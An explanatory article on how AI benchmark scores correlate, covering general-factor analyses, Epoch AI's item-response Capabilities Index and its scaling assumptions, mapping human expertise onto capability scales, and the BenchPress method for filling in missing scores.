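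The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| | Without extra training | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component's share, all 61 models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

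If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means they do so for 88%. After the extra training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest disagreements shrank the most. For example, one question-answering benchmark's average tau with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Equal preparation made the score matrix almost one-dimensional. If unequal preparation were the main source of the correlation, equal preparation should have weakened it. The results instead suggest that uneven practice had been obscuring a shared dimension.

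That dimension also appears to be connected to scale, since models with more training compute tended to score higher on it. Zhang and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, a version of training loss, on text published after the models' release. For base models, perplexity before the extra training predicted benchmark rankings after it well, with an average tau of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51. Such training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text even as it improves benchmark scores.

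The candidate cause that the experiment supports most is a shared quality that improves with scale. But the quality it measures is how well a model does on a task after training for it. A model that could easily learn a skill may still lack it because nobody has trained the model on it. The result is therefore compatible with developers having to pay for data on each skill separately.

The sample also limits the conclusion. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and even within the Qwen family they ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion, so differences in size probably contributed to the high shares. Those differences cannot explain the increase, because the models were the same before and after. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues left out six where training went wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. The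 experiment didn't include frontier models or long tasks such as software repair.

### Deep and contingent worlds

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on 19 benchmarks. Such tables are now common. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, asks why a single model can lead on so many different tests and describes two possible worlds.

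In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

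Burnham gives an example of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, resembles the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because they learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, because both fit the factor-analysis equation x = Lf + e with a single factor f. In the deep world, f is the model's general ability, while in the contingent world it could be the amount its developer spent on every skill. Principal component analysis or factor analysis would find one dominant dimension in either case. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as what happens to programming scores when a developer trains only on mathematics.

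Burnham examined the variation that the main dimension leaves unexplained. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. All the weights he lists for the first component are positive. That component explained about half the variance, a smaller share than in many other studies, though he used more recent and more varied benchmarks than most.

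The second component was only just larger than would be expected from random data, according to parallel analysis. Models with high values did well on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software over many steps, and poorly on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham therefore called the component "Claudiness".

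He considers it slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Filling in missing scores from similar models could exaggerate how alike models in the same family are, because a Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to include other Claude models. The ADeLe Team adds that most of the benchmarks tested reasoning or mathematics.

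Burnham thinks developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers are buying specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough for every task. The researcher shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that a developer now needs only a description of a benchmark's type of task to create targeted data and raise the score. The post gives no measurements to support this, and it also notes that models handle many unfamiliar requests, especially ones that combine familiar elements. Spending on specialised data doesn't settle the question either, because training on one industry's tasks may also improve performance on others.

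### Testing something unusual

Burnham proposes testing this more directly by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that models haven't trained on it, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general component. They should correlate in the deep world, whereas a skill that nobody had worked on would have little connection to the rest in the contingent world.

It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known unusual tests could make transfer between skills look weaker than it is.

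Epoch AI has since built something close to such a test. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and a model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch AI keeps the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on the game. It also reports that models rebuild large software packages almost as well in programming languages with little training data as in popular ones. Both results show that some skill carries over to unfamiliar material.

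They don't show how far it generalizes. The puzzles have the same format as Epoch AI's chess puzzles, and practice at other games could help. Improvement over time also isn't the test Burnham proposed, because scores on unrelated tasks can rise over the same years. A more informative test would be whether models of similar age rank the same way on the puzzles as on the general component.

In August 2026, Epoch AI still treated both explanations as possible. It suggested that a shared factor, if there is one, might largely be how long a model can keep reasoning coherently.

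### Differences between developers

If developers choose which skills to work on, their models should depart from the general trend in characteristic ways. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, published in May 2026, measured how far models from 10 developers depart from its fitted line between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The equation of that line is

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

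A model's residual is its actual GPQA score minus the score this line predicts. A positive residual means the model is better at science questions than its coding score predicts. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench, for which the line predicts 87.7% on GPQA. It got 94.3%, so its residual is +6.6 points.

The average residual was +5.5 for Google's models and −6.9 for Anthropic's, which agrees with Burnham's finding that Claude models lean towards coding and agentic work. The study describes Google's emphasis on reasoning as consistent across releases, but its average leaves out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has a residual of −12.1. Including it would lower Google's five-model average to about +2. Anthropic's residuals aren't consistent either, since Claude Opus 4.6 has a residual of +3.5.

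Much of this could come from how developers run the tests. Giving GPT-5.4 more compute to answer the questions moved its residual by 7.8 points, with no change to the model. Most of the scores also come from the developers. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 10 points, which is more than either company's average residual.

The study also attributes lasting shifts to initial training and temporary ones to later training. It has little direct evidence for this, and states that the residuals describe what changed without explaining why. For every developer with at least four models, it finds a correlation above 0.87 within that developer's models. Those models come from successive releases, so pooling old and new ones could account for much of that correlation.

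Krakauer found another sign of specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what was left of the scores. MATH and GPQA Diamond still rose together (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond moved in opposite directions (−0.80). The average across all ten pairs was −0.24. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights on the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and that alone forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a general trade-off between skills.

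### Skills that nobody is training

Suppose developers buy better training data every year for mathematics, coding and law, but none for diagnosing a faulty machine from the sound it makes. If skills improved only through such targeted investment, scores on the first three would correlate strongly and rise together, while scores on machine diagnosis would stay the same. Data from more models would make the correlation among the three trained skills more certain, but would give no reason to expect progress on the fourth.

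If scores rise together because models have a shared general ability, work on mathematics and coding would also improve machine diagnosis, and a model's general score would help predict how well it diagnoses. The evidence so far suggests that both general ability and training for particular skills play a part. Some reasoning carries over to unfamiliar games and programming languages, but developers still find it worthwhile to buy data for particular skills.

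Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in the contingent world, as long as developers can afford to work on everything. But they would have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark. Train-before-test suggests that a better base model would learn machine diagnosis more easily once someone supplied the training data. When someone would supply the data depends on whether anyone thinks the skill is worth paying for, which cannot be predicted from the correlation among the other scores.

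## Placing models and benchmarks on one capability scale

Analysts can use the correlation between benchmark scores, whatever its cause, to compare models that have never taken the same test. Principal component analysis is poorly suited to this because most model-benchmark pairs have no score and scores follow S-curves. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results appear, handles both problems. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

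### The item response model

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. The index applies this idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

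$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Each model m has one unknown, its capability C_m, and each benchmark b has two, its difficulty D_b and slope α_b. Here σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, a model at 130 has an expected score of 18%, which is the logistic function of 0.15 × (130 − 140) = −1.5. A model at 150 should score 82%, and one at 160 should score 95%. Moving from 140 to 150 adds 32 percentage points, but moving from 150 to 160 adds only 13.

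A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in capability moves a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α points of capability, which is about 18 points in the example. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise in score takes about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

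### How overlapping models link benchmarks

Suppose three models have the following scores, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.15.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 82% | 18% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives a model's capability as

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{\text{logit(score)}}{\alpha_b}$$

The logit of 82% is about 1.5, which puts the middle model 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the logit of 18% is about −1.5, which puts it 10 points below the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult than the easy one. The old model is level with the easy benchmark and the new model is level with the hard one, so the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one, even though they have no benchmark in common.

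The middle model is a good link because both of its scores are far from 0% and 100%. If it had scored 99% and 1%, a small error in either score would have changed the result greatly.

In practice the slopes are also unknown. Estimating one requires at least two models with different capabilities. For example, if two models 20 points apart in capability score 18% and 82% on a benchmark, their logits differ by 3, and the slope is 3/20, or 0.15. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. In the original version, Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks to 1,324 scores, about five scores per unknown. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

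Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each number it estimates. This version allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less noise when a score is near 0 or 100%. For each model's capability, Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values and an interval that contains 90% of them. The calculation uses no release dates, developer names or compute figures, so any trend over time in the results was not built in.

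### Why the scale needs two fixed points

The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the expected scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. An analyst therefore has to fix two of these values to get definite numbers for the rest.

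Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on that scale. The index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because their scores are fixed, these two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

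Because the scale's starting point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The relative sizes of the gaps between models, however, don't depend on the starting point or the units. For example, on the original scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini was at 2.16, slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

A model's value can also change slightly without new scores for that model because, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, new results for other models and benchmarks alter the whole fit.

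### Preparing the scores

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting the curves. To correct for guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test, it turns a raw score of 70% into (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. It makes a similar correction when a benchmark is known to contain faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers and 40% in its hardest, Tier 4. The correction assumes that models get no credit on faulty questions, so the highest achievable score on the lower tiers is 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

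Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, for example from runs with different amounts of reasoning. Epoch AI uses the highest score to capture the upper end of what a model can do. This probably favours heavily tested models slightly, since each extra run is another chance of a lucky result. A model's best settings may also differ between benchmarks, in which case no single configuration achieves all of its listed scores.

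The index leaves out models released before 2023, because there is too little data on them, and models with fewer than four scores. Under the current method, at least four of a model's scores must also fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Scores outside that range give little information about capability, but the index still uses them for models that qualify.

Fourteen of the benchmarks, most of them older, rely on developers' self-reported scores. Developers may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

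The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, because the method counts each benchmark as one item, whether it has 50 questions or 16,000. A collection with many mathematics benchmarks will therefore produce a capability score weighted towards mathematics.

### How well one number reproduces the scores

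Ho and colleagues measured the fit using R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the fitted scores reproduce. Across all benchmarks together, R² was 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Part of that R² comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Within single benchmarks, where only differences between models count, the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

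The largest errors in the fitted scores agree with the earlier evidence that Anthropic's models are relatively strong at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, the fitted score was too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than the fit predicted and several Claude models did worse. The fit was less informative for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which most models had low scores.

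If developers were training heavily for the benchmarks they advertise, models should look more capable on those than on the rest. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks from 2024 onwards that major developers had reported with ones they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a tenth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences nearly as large, so the result is weak evidence either way.

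The scale also tracks METR's time horizon, which was not originally used to build it. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on the scale predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The index now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, so the same check would no longer be independent.

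Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI also rescales the values so that every field improves at the same overall pace as the general index, which means these versions cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than coding.

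### Are equal steps equal?

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. On any one benchmark, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor wherever the model starts. The odds are p/(1 − p) for a score of p, and the factor is e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. A slope of 0.15 gives a factor of 4.5, but the factor is 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. Because no benchmark separates models well over the whole scale, comparing a gain between weak models with a gain between strong ones means comparing different benchmarks, on which the same number of points has different effects.

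*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the size of the steps comes largely from the choice of the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864). On the straight line, going from 50% to 60% takes the same gain in capability as going from 85% to 95%, whereas on the logistic curve the second improvement takes three times as much as the first.

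More generally, one could stretch the upper part of the scale, moving the strongest models and hardest benchmarks further apart, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that every expected score stayed the same. Only the assumption that all benchmarks have the same basic curve rules this out, and Lewis sees little reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way.

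Lewis also found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the tests changed in character as the models did, some of the apparent progress could come from the tests. Lewis acknowledges other explanations, including that the newer benchmarks really separate models more sharply and that the fit accounts for this correctly.

Some distances on the scale are surprising. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people found the first advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second advance feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. Lewis thinks there is no reason to expect distances on the scale to match people's impressions.

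Data can sometimes show that one curve fits better than another. Lewis notes that chess ratings moved to the logistic curve because it predicted upsets better than the normal distribution did. AI benchmark scores near 0 and 100% are mostly too noisy for this comparison, but Lewis expects that other reasonable curves would give broadly similar results.

A reply to Lewis's post points out that temperature scales also depend on convention. Thermometers based on different physical properties can disagree between their calibration points, but temperature is useful because it predicts things people care about. By that standard, the index should be judged on what it predicts. Another reply states that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already accepts Lewis's criticism.

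Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to a 16-fold increase in task length. Steady growth on the index would then mean exponential growth in time horizon, and the scores don't show which measure is closer to growth in ability.

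The objection matters little for rankings or estimates of missing scores, because stretching the scale changes neither. It matters much more for claims about how fast AI is improving, including forecasts that extend a straight line on the index.

### Human test-takers and four skills

A capability score of 150 is easier to interpret if people are on the scale too, so *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta* added human scores from the literature. This was a problem because the tasks that are hard for people are often not the ones that are hard for models.

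On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, three volunteers got almost everything right. Many AI models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on the physics test. A single capability scale cannot fit both results, whatever difficulty and slope each test is given, because it would have to place people above these models on one test and below them on the other.

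The researchers responded in August 2026 by giving each test-taker four abilities. Their formula is the four-skill version of the item response model:

$$\text{expected score} = \gamma_b + (1-\gamma_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here θ_mk is test-taker m's level on skill k, a_bk is how much benchmark b draws on that skill, d_b sets the benchmark's difficulty, and γ_b is the score expected from guessing. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The test-takers included nine levels of human expertise, from the average person to committees of experts.

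Only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the four-skill model at first settled on different sets of skills. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and each new release in a family of models was likely, but not certain, to improve on the last. With these in place, all the runs agreed on the four skills, which the researchers named after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

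- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract and visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and the physics test.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks such as software repair and freelance projects.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests on which most models already score highly.

The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. But the comparison included people and the benchmarks that people find easy, which are the hardest cases for a single scale, so a single scale may work better when comparing only AI models.

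The best models ranked above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the top model scored 94.6% and experts in the field scored 81.2%. But these tests reward broad recall, and every model since 2023 ranked above the human levels on this skill, including models that could do little useful science. On agentic capabilities, the best models were roughly level with skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, they were probably above the average person but below experts.

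The human positions are uncertain. Four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. Some of the human scores come from very few people. The comparison means little for legacy question answering, because nobody had run its defining tests on the newest models.

A benchmark's difficulty on the general index is therefore its difficulty for AI models. Knowing that most people can do a task tells us little about where it belongs on the scale, and current models may easily pass a test that most people fail.

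### Benchmarks on which every model scores zero

A score near either limit also gives only a rough estimate of where a model or benchmark belongs on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of FrontierMath Tier 4, where a score of 50% implies a capability of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The expected score p rises with capability at a rate of αp(1 − p), which is about five times lower at 95% than at 50%, so the same error in the score corresponds to a much larger error in capability.

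This calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, but they are usually less noisy near their minimum and maximum. With Epoch AI's own noise formula, the uncertainty grows more slowly but still without bound as the score approaches zero.

The same applies to difficulty, because the formula contains only the difference between capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest new benchmarks, since most available scores were on the flat part of the curve.

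When every model scores zero, as on benchmark D in the earlier example, the scores rule out difficulties that the best models have already reached, but they set no upper limit and give almost no information about the slope. The data fit both a steep curve with its midpoint just beyond the best model and a shallow curve with its midpoint far beyond it. The Bayesian program would still estimate both difficulty and slope, based mostly on the range of difficulties it allows and the slopes of other benchmarks. Another zero from a model of similar capability would hardly change either estimate.

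## Filling in the missing scores of existing models

The item response formula gives an expected score for every pair of model and benchmark, including untested pairs. But it describes each model with one number, so two models with the same number get the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one is much better at coding. BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built to fill in missing scores, allows for such differences. It is meant to save time and money on testing. Some developers now report 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and they run the same tests many times during development, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

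### How BenchPress estimates a score

BenchPress starts from the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks described earlier, which has 2,604 known scores and 8,568 empty cells. It first converts percentages to logits, then standardises each benchmark using its known scores. For model m and benchmark b, it estimates the standardised score as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

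Here x̄ is the average of all known standardised scores, x̄_m the average for the model and x̄_b the average for the benchmark. The two terms in brackets are the offsets for the model and the benchmark, respectively. The last two terms correct for some models doing unusually well or badly on certain benchmarks. Each model has two numbers, u_m1 and u_m2, and each benchmark has two matching ones.

Standardising sets every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄_b are zero and the estimate is the model's average plus the correction. BenchPress restores the benchmark's own level at the end, when it reverses the standardisation and turns the logit back into a percentage.

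Suppose a model scores on average 0.8 standard deviations above the other models on the tests it has taken. On the benchmark with the missing score, the known scores have a mean logit of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Using only this offset, the estimated logit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0, or a score of 73%. If the model is relatively weak on this kind of task and the correction is −0.2, the logit falls to 0.8 and the estimated score to 69%.

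BenchPress starts with random values for the numbers in the correction. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and finds the models' numbers that best fit the known scores. Then it holds the models' numbers fixed, improves the benchmarks' numbers, and repeats both steps. A penalty on large values keeps it from fitting a handful of scores too closely. BenchPress does this from ten random starts and averages the results.

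The offset's weakness is that it compares a model only with others evaluated on the same tests. A strong model evaluated mostly alongside other strong models will look average, and the correction has to compensate for this underestimate.

### How accurate the estimates are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, estimated them from the rest of the matrix, and repeated this with different random halves. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. Relative to the true score, the median error was 15.6% when they used the benchmark's average for every model, 11.8% when they added the model's offset, and 7.8% when they also added the two-factor correction.

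An error of 4.6 points is not much larger than the differences between published scores for the same model on the same test. Running a test twice can change a model's score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. The matrix mixes scores from many sources, so BenchPress estimates the score someone would probably publish, which may differ from the result of a carefully controlled test.

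Some errors are much larger than the median. An interval must span about 27 points to contain the true score 90% of the time. When at least one of two models' scores on a benchmark was an estimate, BenchPress put the models in the right order 84% of the time. This rose to 92% when their true scores differed by at least five points.

It is possible to tell in advance which estimates are more reliable. Errors tend to be smaller when the model and the benchmark both have many known scores and when several different completion methods agree. Among the 20% of estimates that looked most reliable by these signs, the median error was 1.8 points.

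Estimates also got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the missing one, but removing all the benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference. Researchers can therefore estimate a missing mathematics score from other kinds of test, which fits Epoch AI's finding that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them.

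The method also works on other data. On scores from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a larger public collection, the median errors were 2.9 and 7.0. On an August 2026 update of the original matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted missing scores about as well as BenchPress when given the scores of five similar models with all names hidden. Its median error was 4.7 points, which fell to 3.5 when the names were visible. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores, so the lower error is a poor guide to how well it would predict a new model's scores.

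### One factor or several for prediction

BenchPress uses two factors because two gave the lowest error when Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors in a simpler completion method without separate offsets. When they held out the 17 newest models, two factors still worked best on logits, while one, two and three worked about equally well on raw percentages. They describe the matrix as "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model capture most of what can be predicted. BenchPress uses three numbers per model, one for each factor and one for the model's offset.

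Models may have more than two abilities. Each extra factor adds 217 numbers to estimate, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from only 2,604 scores. Adding a factor for a real but minor ability could make predictions worse because the data are too sparse to measure it.

All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on the first factor, which resembles the general factor in earlier studies. The second factor separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web research. It does not rank models by strength, since the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher value on it than GPT-5.5.

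*One Capability or Many?* tested whether extra factors help even when a factor analysis finds only one. It used 96 model configurations, all with scores on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Some configurations were the same model with different reasoning settings. Four of the benchmarks represent economically useful work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and two tests of customer service with software tools. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance.

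The study first tested whether the four economic benchmarks had a factor of their own. Parallel analysis found only one factor, both before and after adjusting for release dates, so by this structural test the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability. Before the adjustment, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, or 7.6% of the total variance, and it had to exceed 1.57 to count as a second factor.

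The study then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 scores explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it was almost the same with only one configuration of each model.

The two results disagree partly because the tests have different thresholds. Parallel analysis counts a second pattern only if it is larger than chance would produce in a table of 96 rows and 12 columns. A weaker pattern can still slightly improve predictions for many models. The predictive test can detect this because it compares two predictions for the same model, so whatever makes that model hard to predict affects both.

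The tests are also suited to different questions, and the predictive test is more relevant to filling in missing scores. The extra factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more than predictions of the economic ones. They therefore capture differences among models that matter throughout the table, and give little reason to think that economic work depends on a separate ability.

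The advantage of using several factors depended on the prediction method. It appeared with two kinds of linear regression but reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The researchers had not chosen a method in advance. When they hid one economic benchmark, they kept the other three among the predictors, so the test does not show how well academic benchmarks alone would predict economic ones.

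### Choosing which benchmarks to run

If a few scores largely determine the rest, a developer could run a small set of benchmarks and estimate the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built such a set one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that reduced the overall error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With these five, the median error was 3.9 points. A cheaper set, which replaced three of them with a code-editing test and two sets of competition mathematics problems, had an error of 4.5 points.

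These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they used to measure the error, and counted each known score as an estimate with no error. They recommend choosing the benchmarks again whenever the matrix changes.

In a stricter test, Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, used one group of models to choose benchmarks and then predicted the scores of another group. The predictions were good where data were plentiful. Across 5,452 models with scores on all 57 MMLU subjects, five well-chosen subjects explained 92% of the variance in the others, and five random subjects explained 89%, so the choice made little difference.

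On an earlier BenchPress matrix, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no method of selecting benchmarks did significantly better than choosing them at random. One method chose five benchmarks that should have explained 76% of the variance, according to its estimated correlations, but its predictions were slightly worse than using each benchmark's average. Smola attributes the failure to sparse data, which leaves too few models with scores on the same benchmarks to estimate correlations reliably. For example, GDPval and the web research test WideSearch have a correlation of 0.99 in the BenchPress matrix, but only five models have scores on both.

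This is consistent with BenchPress's 4.6-point error, because BenchPress had half of each model's scores, while Smola's predictions used scores from at most the five selected benchmarks, and some models had scores on only a few of those. But it suggests that the exact list of five benchmarks is less certain than the general finding that scores overlap.

Smola also found that benchmarks chosen without regard to a particular group of tests predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did. A developer interested in an unusual skill would need to include tests of that skill when choosing which benchmarks to run.

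### Models released after the data

In the main BenchPress test, the matrix could include models released after the one whose scores were missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran another test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and used it to estimate the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

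The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the known scores again count as having no error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores. Revealing ten of them adds ten errors of zero, so the median of all 21 errors is essentially the smallest error among the 11 predicted scores. The effect is weaker for models with more scores.

| New model | Scores in the matrix | Earlier models | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
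|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 47 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 52 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 56 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 43 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

A typical model in the test had 34 scores. When ten of them are known, those ten count as errors of zero, so the reported median is about the seventh or eighth smallest of the 24 real errors instead of the twelfth or thirteenth. The three models with more than 60 scores give a better idea of the accuracy with ten known scores. Their errors were between 4.2 and 5.7 points, though these figures also include the zeros.

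The gain from knowing five scores instead of one is more convincing. For GPT-5, the error fell from 14.0 points to 4.7, and five zeros among 67 scores can explain only a small part of that drop. One score gives little information about a model's strengths and weaknesses, and may be unusually high or low.

In this test, GPT-5 already existed and had been run on several benchmarks. Those scores showed how strong it was, and earlier models' scores showed how results on different benchmarks usually correlate. Without any scores for GPT-5, BenchPress could not have predicted how strong it would be or when OpenAI would release it. Forecasts made before a model exists need to get that information from another source.

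### When the new model is stronger than the others

Newer models are not always stronger. The 27 models included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 nano, which came out after larger and more capable models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined the case where every model to be predicted is stronger than those used to fit the method.

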